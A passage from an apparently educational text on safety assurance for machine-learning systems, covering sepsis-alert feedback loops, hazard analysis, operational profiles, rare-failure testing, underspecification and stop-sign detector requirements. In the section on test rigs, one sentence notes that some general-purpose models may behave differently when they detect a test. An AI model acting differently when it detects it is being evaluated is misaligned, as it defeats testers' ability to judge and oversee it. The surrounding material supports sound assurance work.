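The last row of the table shows how a hospital's routine can limit how well a model works. The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they take and analyse blood. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Alerts that catch 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catch only about 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed. Faster blood tests could raise that figure without any change to the model.

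The alerts also remain a burden. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They recommend that hospitals test the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. Their study was not designed to measure whether the new version saves lives.

Users can also affect a model's performance through what they tell it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers described a problem in their own words, the results were worse than with a Google search.

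### Feedback

In a feedback loop, a model's output changes what people do, and their actions change the data that the model later receives or that researchers use to judge it. Sepsis alerts could create such a loop. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient also had signs of organ failure, the record would then show sepsis and the alert would look correct, even if the doctor would otherwise have ordered neither.

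Conversely, an alert can look like a false alarm because it led to early treatment and the patient never developed sepsis. A model retrained on such records could learn that similar patients are at low risk and stop raising the alerts that had protected them.

The original Epic model had another possible feedback loop because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Such an order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. If doctors began to wait for an alert before ordering antibiotics, the model would lose one of the signs it relied on.

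Evidence that any of this happened is weak. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that changes in doctors' behaviour may have inflated the new model's apparent accuracy, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after its introduction. This finding is only partly reassuring because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original model, so any effect of alerts in general could be present in the earlier rates too. Extra diagnoses and prevented cases could also cancel each other out in the overall rate. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

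### Change over time

A deployed model can become unsafe because someone changes another part of the system. Two of Anthropic's faults in 2025 became worse this way. In one case, engineers noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in the fast method for finding likely tokens, and removing it let that error affect users.

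The routing error grew after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread requests among its servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers rose from an initial 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, two days later. When complaints increased, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed ordinary.

The people a model serves can also change. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* looked back at Thai patients whose eyes had been photographed in two rounds of screening. Cases were harder to diagnose in the second round, and sensitivity, the share of cases detected, was lower. A likely reason is that the first round had already picked out many of the obvious cases. If so, a clinic that tests a model on newcomers may overestimate how well it will work for returning patients. The study covered only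 two rounds. Its authors expected the trend to continue but did not test this.

Organisations change too. A driverless taxi company might cut the number of remote staff, or put the same staff in charge of twice as many cars. A stranded car would then wait longer for help.

### Looking for causes before release

Hazard analysis helps a team to think of such causes before they do any harm. One widely used method is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineers Leveson and Thomas developed. It rests on the idea that accidents can result from poor control of a system even when each part works as designed. ISO's draft of the road vehicle standard included an annex on applying it to automated vehicles. The method has four steps:

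1. List the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary within which the team has some control. For the self-driving car, injury is a loss, and entering a junction without stopping is a hazard.
2. Draw a control diagram. It shows who or what controls each process, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. The car's decision component controls the brakes, for example, and managers control where the fleet drives.
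3. Identify unsafe control actions, by asking how each action could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which are the circumstances that could bring about those unsafe actions.

For the last two steps, an analysis of the car's braking might include these entries:

| How braking can be unsafe | Example | Possible loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake | It drives past a stop sign | An update changed how the software resizes images |
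| The car brakes when it should not | It stops on a motorway | The detector misjudged the position of a sign on the exit |
| The car brakes too late | It starts 20 metres from the junction at 30 mph | A replacement computer processes images more slowly |
| The car stops braking too soon | It rolls into the junction | The database of nearby objects discarded the sign |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found the steps worked but needed some adaptation, and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

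Analysts using PHASE consider losses beyond injury and damage, such as a loss of privacy. They set the boundaries of the analysis around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers can control their data and design choices but not exactly what the model learns. PHASE also allows for changes in a component's role. For example, a sepsis alert that was only advice effectively controls doctors if the hospital requires them to follow it. PHASE adds loss scenarios in which safeguards don't keep up with retraining, updates or wider use of a system.

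In the sepsis case, the analysis identified the hazard that a clinician misunderstands an alert and makes the wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues note that an audit of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this hazard, because it arises from the interaction between the model and its user.

The results depend heavily on the analysts, who choose what to include. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the flexibility of PHASE can weaken an analysis if analysts use it carelessly. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback poorly represents people who make decisions together or influence one another informally. In their three case studies, they checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Such checks can expose mistakes, but they do not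 measure what share of the real hazards the analysis missed.

A list of loss scenarios also doesn't show how often each will occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a more quantitative method for cars, which starts from a hazardous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and works backwards to the patterns of error in each component that would produce it. Engineers can then set a limit on how often each pattern may occur. The calculation needs models of the car, the road and the other traffic, so any condition missing from those models will be missing from the result.

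No such method can supply technical knowledge that the analysts lack. An STPA of Claude's serving software could well have included the scenario "the software chooses the wrong token", but it could not have revealed that an eight-month-old workaround was hiding an error that appeared only at certain batch sizes. The engineers discovered that by investigating the live system after users complained.

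## Why training and pre-release testing can miss them

Analysts will overlook some causes, so a team also relies on tests to expose hazards that are not on its list. A model can pass those tests and still be unsafe in use, for four reasons:

1. A test measures the error rate under the tested mix of conditions, and the mix in use may differ.
2. Rare failures show up only in very large samples.
3. Models with equal test scores can behave differently in use.
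4. A test rig leaves out parts of the host system and its users.

Engineers have an answer to each of these, and some of the answers have led to better tests.

### The tested mix of conditions

Suppose a team divides everything the stop-sign detector might meet into conditions that do not overlap. If condition *i* makes up a share πᵢ of the cases, and the detector's error rate in that condition is eᵢ, the overall error rate is

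R = Σ πᵢeᵢ

In a test, the shares depend on which images the team collected. In use, they are the operational profile.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of signs when a low sun shines into the camera and 0.08% in all other conditions. Low sun makes up 0.2% of the test cases but 5% of the cases on the road, because the company's routes run east to west and its cars are busiest at rush hour.

| | Share of B | Misses in B | Misses elsewhere | Overall error rate |
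|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.2% | 0.020% | 0.080% | 0.10% |
| Use | 5% | 0.500% | 0.076% | 0.58% |

The detector's error rate in use is nearly six times its error rate in the test, although it performs exactly as well in each condition as it did in the test. The test would also mislead anyone deciding what to fix, because condition B accounts for a fifth of the misses in the test and 87% of those on the road.

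A language model's accuracy can depend heavily on which questions its users ask. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks four questions like those in the easier set for every one like those in the harder set could expect about 84% correct answers. With the ratio reversed, the figure would be about 62%, and nobody has measured which ratio is typical.

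A test can also make a model look worse than it will be in use. AMLAS verification data are weighted towards hard cases, so the miss rate on them does not estimate the miss rate on the road. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. The two can lead to very different assessments of the same software. In an old study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing a hundred of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

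If the team knows the operational profile, it can correct for the mix by testing B as heavily as it likes and reweighting the results. Suppose it tests 10,000 approaches to a sign, half of them in B, and the detector misses 500 signs in B and 4 elsewhere. B is ten times as common in this test as on the road, so each miss in B counts as 0.1. Each of the other misses counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted total is 57.6 misses in 10,000, or 0.58%, which is the correct rate for the road. Extra testing in B also makes the estimate more precise. A test of the same size in the original proportions would include only 20 cases of B, and two misses among those 20 would be compatible with an error rate in B anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

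Reweighting works for conditions that the team has listed and whose frequency it knows, but before release the team has no log of actual use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models that work together, handles this by treating the profile as uncertain. If the stop-sign team can say only that B will make up 2% to 8% of cases, the error rate in use lies between 0.28% and 0.87%, and the safety case should hold at the higher figure.

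If a condition is missing from the list, there are no results for it to reweight. The error rate within a condition is also an average and can change. If B includes clean and dirty lenses, a move to a dustier town raises the error rate in B even if the sun is low no more often than before. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to include such variation by estimating how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. They still need an operational profile, which they combine with this estimate to get the probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

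An error rate should be stated with the operational profile it was measured under, just as a safety claim should be stated with the setting it applies to. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of an evaluation's claim.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the safety case needs evidence that the detector misses fewer than one sign in 10,000. If each approach to a sign is an independent trial and the detector misses with probability *p*, it gets through *n* approaches without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants this probability to be no more than some small number α:

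(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For *p* = 1/10,000 and α = 0.0001, *n* is about 92,100. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so a failure rate 100 times lower requires about 100 times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, α = 5% | Trials needed, α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
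| 1 in 100 | 299 | 917 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 92,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 921 million |

These numbers assume that the detector never fails during the test. Here α is the probability that a detector with failure rate *p* passes the test, not the probability that a detector that has passed is that bad. That second probability also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

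Testing may be enough to support modest claims. Zhao imagines a company that will accept a customer-support chatbot only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. By the same formula, 119 independent conversations without such a failure would meet that requirement.

The stop-sign claim requires much more testing. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, 92,100 approaches take about 460,000 miles of driving. Counting images instead of approaches does not help, because misses cluster within an approach. If the detector either finds or misses the sign in all 37 images from an approach, 92,100 images amount to only about 2,490 trials. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000 would then pass the test 78% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if the images were independent.

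Engineers recognised the problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. For an aircraft system limited to one failure in a billion hours, the formula with α = 5% requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only about even odds of running for the next 1,000 without failing.

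Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Strigini (2021) cites this calculation and the 1993 work in concluding that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a longer future period.

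### Conservative Bayesian inference

However, hardly anyone proposes to rely on testing alone. By the time a car reaches the road, its developers have design reviews, laboratory results and experience with similar systems, none of which the mileage estimates include. Zhao, Robu and colleagues object to this omission and use conservative Bayesian inference to count the earlier evidence without overstating it.

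Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few assessors could defend one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the detector misses no more than one sign in 100,000. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

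Let *p*₀ be the developers' target for the failure rate, *a* the assessor's initial confidence that the detector meets it, and *p* the higher failure rate that the safety case has to rule out. If the detector passes *n* trials without a failure, the least favourable prior is one in which a good detector only just meets the target and a bad one is only just worse than *p*. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = a(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [a(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ]

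With *a* = 0.9, *p*₀ = 1/100,000 and *p* = 1/10,000, confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 approaches without a miss, compared with about 30,000 under the earlier formula with α = 5%. The comparison is rough because α is a property of the test, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about the detector.

The reduction in testing depends on that initial 90% confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 approaches, which is no reduction at all. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest basing the initial confidence on independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems, and using formal methods for questioning experts. But machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance before operation, as *Assessing Safety-Critical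 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) acknowledges. The prior confidence that would make testing practical is therefore especially hard to justify for the systems that need it. The 2020 paper still finds that the method supports feasible arguments for some reliability levels and prior beliefs.

A single failure can undo a great deal of evidence. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Their illustrative target is about one failure in nine billion decisions. Suppose the assessor knows from the evidence only that the total failure rate cannot be zero. The least favourable prior then allows that a good monitor never misses a danger and errs only by intervening needlessly. If the monitor misses one danger, the assessor must conclude that it is a bad one.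 Confidence in it falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

Confidence in a monitor can recover after a failure if there is evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure, and then needs about 10 trillion more to restore confidence. An analysis that ignores failure type would require roughly a thousandth as many. If a log records failures but not their type, an assessment that looks cautious can therefore be far too optimistic.

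They also calculate what happens if the assessor has some doubt that the trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulate, confidence rises at first but later falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures could come from a poor monitor that has stayed in easy conditions. More testing of the same kind cannot rule this out. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses the impractical mileage requirements differently, by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. This makes an unvaried record easier to spot, but leaves fewer trials for each estimate.

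### Equal scores, different behaviour

Every stop sign in a typical training set is a red octagon with the word "stop" on it. A detector could learn to rely mainly on the colour, the shape or the word, and any of these would produce a good score on similar test images. The choice matters when a sign has faded or a sticker covers the word. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores, and neither the data nor the score determines which one the team will get.

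In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how large the differences can be. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the model's starting values. They then tested each copy on ordinary images, artificially corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

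| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Average scores also didn't show how often the copies disagreed about individual images. Two copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet itself.

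Underspecification differs from a misleading training set in that some copies of a model may be fine and others not, and the usual test cannot tell them apart. When the training set is misleading, all copies share the defect. For example, if every cancerous mole in the training photographs has a surgeon's ink mark beside it, any well-trained model will tend to rely on the ink.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that screens retinal photographs. Scores from ten versions trained with different seeds varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Their evidence on skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one type, and they called that analysis exploratory. A larger image classifier, pre-trained on 300 million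 images, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its versions varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, so greater scale had not removed the problem.

Later studies confirm parts of this. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets while varying one source of randomness at a time. Networks with nearly equal accuracy still disagreed on individual cases, and sometimes used different features to reach the same answer. Changing the starting values often led to more disagreement than changing the order of the training data. All the tests used data like the training data, so they show that the networks are not interchangeable, but they don't show how the networks would behave after a shift in the data.

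Language models vary in the same way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two versions of a model that are both 60% accurate but give the same prediction in only 20% of cases, the smallest overlap those scores allow. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score for the answers of a small Llama model, fine-tuned in the same way on the same data, could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

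The best counterevidence is in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared a wide range of models on ordinary test data and on shifted data, such as satellite images and wildlife photographs from new settings. Models that did better on the ordinary data usually did better on the shifted data too, and the relationship was strong. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) adds theoretical support by proving that if the inputs shift only slightly, models that were close to the best before the shift remain close to the best after it.

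These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models of different designs and training sizes, whose scores were often far apart. A trend across such models can be strong without helping anyone choose among 50 copies that all score 75.9%. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images from hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise wrong labels in noisy data, the relationship can almost reverse, with better test scores going with worse results after a shift.

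Test accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a system will recognise that an input is unlike its training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. Up to about 76% accuracy, more accurate models were better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Above that, more accurate models were very slightly worse at it.

The company will install only one copy, so the other 49 are irrelevant to the safety case if the team has tested that copy in the conditions it will meet. For untested conditions, the spread among copies shows how little can be inferred from the installed copy's ordinary score. If the company later updates the detector by retraining it on the same data with a new seed, the earlier results in fog or with dirty lenses are no longer direct evidence about the detector in the car, even if the ordinary score is the same. D'Amour and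 colleagues advise treating a stress test result as evidence about one trained model, not about the method that produced it. Comparing methods requires several trained copies. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

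### What a test rig leaves out

Failures can also arise outside the detector. A test that feeds stored images to a detector and scores its answers leaves out the camera, the car's computer, the database of nearby objects and the brakes. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 200, and the database, when full, discards one in every 100 signs the detector has found. The car then fails to act on about 1.5% of signs, three times the rate in the detector's test results, even though both components might meet their own requirements.

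Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. Information passes from sensors through the model to planning software and then to physical actions, and some of it can be lost at each step. For instance, a detector might report a sign with 55% confidence, but the next program might receive only the word "sign". They recommend that engineers specify for each connection what the data mean, how uncertain they are and under what conditions they are reliable. Tests can then check for mismatches.

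Engineers also test whole vehicles. AMLAS requires tests of the model in its host system, and a car on a test track has real brakes and a real database. Such tests can find the database fault, but they are slow. If a rig can process a million stored images in a day and a car can make only a few hundred approaches, the vehicle test produces far fewer trials and is less likely to reveal rare failures. Teams therefore usually run many more trials on a component than on the whole vehicle.

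Users are the hardest part of deployment to include in testing. Test drivers know they are in a test and watch the car closely, while passengers may be asleep. Laboratory work on the eye-screening model could not have shown how nurses in the Thai clinics would cope with rejected images during a busy morning. Users also change their behaviour after months with a system, which is longer than most trials last. Some general-purpose models may also behave differently if they detect a test.

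### Simulation, stress tests, silent trials and staged release

Simulation mainly helps with sample size. A team can run millions of approaches, choose the mix of conditions, and include collisions that nobody could safely stage. It can also simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweight the results, as with condition B. But a simulator reproduces only the causes of failure its developers have built into it. If mud on the lens causes one miss in 10,000 approaches and the simulator has no mud, a billion perfect runs provide no evidence about that risk. The team's conclusions therefore depend on the simulated trials resembling real ones, and it needs real data to show that they do.

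Stress tests are the most direct response to underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A team can score the detector separately for each subgroup, such as old and new signs. It can test the detector on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from another camera. It can also change one detail of an image, such as adding a sticker, and check whether the answer changes when it should not. If two copies of the detector score equally on the ordinary test, the team can use stress tests to choose between them.

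Success on one stress test may not carry over to another. When D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 versions of a language model a range of stress tests, scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated. A detector that works well in fog could still work badly with stickers. Stress tests also measure error rates in particular conditions but not how common those conditions are, so they cannot by themselves give the overall error rate in use.

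In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. A company could install the stop-sign detector in cars with human drivers and compare its output with the stop signs actually on the road. The trial replaces the team's guess about the mix of conditions with the real mix, at least for the routes and seasons it covers. If the detector runs on the same computer and camera as the final product, the trial also tests much of the equipment that a laboratory rig leaves out.

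Sample size remains a problem. Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by the safety monitor, with four failures. Even if the decisions were independent, an assessor could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 5,500.

Someone also has to judge which outputs were wrong. A person can check a stop-sign detection against the recording, but judging a decision to brake requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. If the monitor runs silently without affecting the car, later recordings may show whether the danger was real. Once the monitor can intervene, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Researchers can simulate the alternative, including how other drivers might have reacted, but Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

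In a silent trial, the system runs but nobody acts on its output, so the trial cannot show how users respond. For example, nurses never see the alerts, so the trial cannot reveal whether they would start to ignore them. Nor can it reveal whether passengers would learn to trust an automated car, because a human is driving. The data may also differ from what the system would receive in deployment. A human driver who slows early for a junction gives the camera more time and a steadier view than the automated car might.

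Staged release includes those consequences. A company puts a few cars into service, waits for evidence, and then expands. This is the only one of the four remedies that tests the complete system with ordinary users, which exposes them to the remaining risk, but the small scale limits the harm. If an undiscovered fault causes an injury every 100,000 miles, a fleet driving 10,000 miles a week will injure someone about once every ten weeks, while one driving a million miles a week will injure ten people a week.

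A system's failure-free mileage can guide how quickly to expand its deployment. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has driven *T* miles without a failure has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *m*) of completing the next *m* miles without one. A million failure-free miles therefore justify 95% confidence in only about the next 53,000. Prior evidence about the design can justify longer stages of deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this process called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to make the predictions for each stage. Safe operation in one stage then supports a stronger prediction for the next.

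The calculation assumes that future miles will be like past ones, but companies tend to start on wide streets in dry weather and later expand to city centres and winter driving. Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant changes to the software or the operating environment. A million miles without a failure in the suburbs is good evidence for suburban driving, but the company needs separate evidence for driving in a city centre on a snowy night.

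## What business understanding and modelling claim in advance

The argument for deploying the stop-sign detector relies on claims made long before testing, when people decided where the cars would drive and what the service was for.

### Business understanding as safety claims

Chapman and colleagues divide the business understanding phase of CRISP-DM into tasks, each with written outputs. The team that deploys the model will treat several of these outputs as true, although none of them is a safety document. Suppose a company is planning a driverless taxi service for a small town.

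**Objectives.** The company wants to carry passengers across town day and night without a driver. The implicit safety claim is that some version of this service has a tolerable risk. Chapman and colleagues warn that customers often have competing objectives. Here, quick journeys conflict with slow approaches to junctions, and somebody has to decide between them.

The company might set a success criterion that 95% of trips arrive within five minutes of the estimated time. If managers use this figure to decide whether to expand the service, they are also claiming that a service that meets it is safe enough to expand. Under the CRISP-DM guide, the team should record who judges any subjective criteria. This record is also useful in a safety case because a reviewer can then ask what that person knew.

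**Assumptions.** Some assumptions are about the data, and the team can check them during the project. Others are "non-verifiable assumptions about the business", which Chapman and colleagues consider particularly important to list if they affect the validity of the results. For example, the taxi company might assume that the council will keep branches away from its stop signs. The safety claim is that the council does this now and will continue to do so. No data set can confirm what the council will do next year, but anyone can inspect the signs once the service is running.

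The company may allow only a cheap computer in each car, and this constraint limits the size of the model. The implicit claim is that a safe detector can run on that computer. This claim fits in AMLAS's model learning template, which includes a context node for constraints such as cost and resources. Paterson and colleagues also expect the team to show that design decisions made for other reasons do not compromise the safety requirements.

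The CRISP-DM guide also calls for a list of risks, but these are events that could delay the project or make it fail. Its cost-benefit analysis compares the project's costs with the benefits to the business. A pedestrian's injury might appear in neither, so a safety team cannot simply reuse these outputs as a hazard analysis.

### Business success is not a safety requirement

In the factory example from Studer and colleagues, the model must be more than 97% accurate. Suppose the factory makes brake parts and 2% of them are defective. A model that approves every part would meet the criterion with 98% accuracy while letting every defective part through.

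Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might also improve the true-positive rate, the share of defective parts that the model catches. They present this as a further optimisation, but for brake parts a minimum rate would have to be a condition of release. If the factory can tolerate one defective part in 10,000, the model has to catch about 99.5% of defective parts, however accurately it classifies good ones.

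Business criteria usually allow this kind of compensation. A taxi that ignores doubtful stop signs makes fewer needless stops, so its punctuality may improve as it becomes more dangerous. CRISP-DM doesn't prevent a company from adding a safety limit to its success criteria, but the limit has to come from an analysis of how people could get hurt.

### When the target is a proxy

After setting the objectives, a CRISP-DM team translates them into something a model can predict. In Chapman and colleagues' example, the objective of selling more from a catalogue becomes predicting how many widgets each customer will buy. By choosing this quantity, the team implicitly claims that predicting it will serve the objective. A quantity that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy.

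A well-known example of a harmful proxy comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that helped a hospital system choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict health costs, which are much easier to obtain from insurance records.

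The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

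Better modelling would not have solved this problem. With more data and a lower prediction error, the program would have reproduced the difference in costs more faithfully. A test against held-out cost records could not reveal the error either, because it used the same proxy. The researchers found the error by comparing the scores with a separate measure of patients' health. They then worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

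The original Epic sepsis model, which defined sepsis by billing codes, had a similar weakness. In both cases, a safety case could have stated the proxy as a claim, for example "patients with equal predicted costs have equal health needs". Someone would then have had to look for evidence, and the hospital's own records contained evidence against the claim.

### From missed signs to safety requirements

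For the stop-sign detector, AMLAS scoping starts from the number of signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The team then has to allow for the camera, which takes many images of each sign, and for the decision component, which can act on any of them. Paterson and colleagues end up with three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
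- **SR2:** The probability of detecting a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR1 is meant to prevent a collision at the junction. SR2 concerns needless stops, which can lead to a rear-end collision or make another driver overtake suddenly. SR3 is meant to keep the car from obeying a sign that applies to a different road.

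The numbers make sense only alongside claims about the rest of the car. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so SR2 permits up to 360 false detections an hour. A car that braked for each of them would be unusable. If the decision component waits for three detections in a row before braking, and false detections are independent, the car will make a false stop about once every 28 hours. But independence is unlikely, because Paterson and colleagues mention trees and advertising boards as possible causes, and a board that causes a false detection in one image may well do so in each of the next 20.

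The 95% in SR1 can also be read as applying either to all images together or to each sign separately. Under the first reading, a detector could meet the requirement even if one sign in 20 were so faded that it missed that sign in every image, provided it found all the others every time. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car would pass ten undetected signs over that distance. Under the second reading, the detector may miss each sign in only about three of the 60 images that the camera takes as the car covers 80 metres at 30 miles per hour. The phrase "any stop sign" favours the second, stricter reading, but a test report with a single percentage for the whole data set supports only the first.

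### From safety requirements to a test score

In the second stage of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues replace these with a single performance requirement for the model, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. A second requirement, MLR2, applies the same minimum across the listed ranges of rain, fog, light and damage.

Mean average precision takes some explaining. The detector draws a box around each supposed sign and gives it a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. If the team accepts boxes with lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

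AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision is the mean of this figure across all object classes. Stop signs are the only class here, so the two are equal.

Now take a detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test images and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9. It never finds the remaining signs, so precision counts as 0 from there on:

AP = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

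This detector meets MLR1 but misses 10% of signs, twice as many as SR1 allows. It may still be safe if its misses are scattered at random, since the car gets many images of each sign. If it misses the same tenth of signs in every image, the car drives past 20 of them per 1,000 miles. The detector meets MLR1 in both cases, so meeting MLR1 does not establish SR1.

It also does not establish SR2. Suppose half the test images contain a stop sign, and the detector finds all of them but also reports a sign in 5% of the other images, with similar confidence. About 95% of its boxes are correct, so its average precision is about 0.95, although its false alarm rate is five times the limit. The score also depends on how common signs are in the test. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car is within 80 metres of a sign for about 1% of the distance it drives, so only about one in six of this detector's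 reports on the road would be correct.

The requirement on position fails in a similar way. Developers usually measure overlap by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common threshold for a correct box is 0.5. A box inside the true one with half its area just passes, and its sides are 71% as long as they should be. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 113 metres, an error of 33 metres where SR3 allows 1.2.

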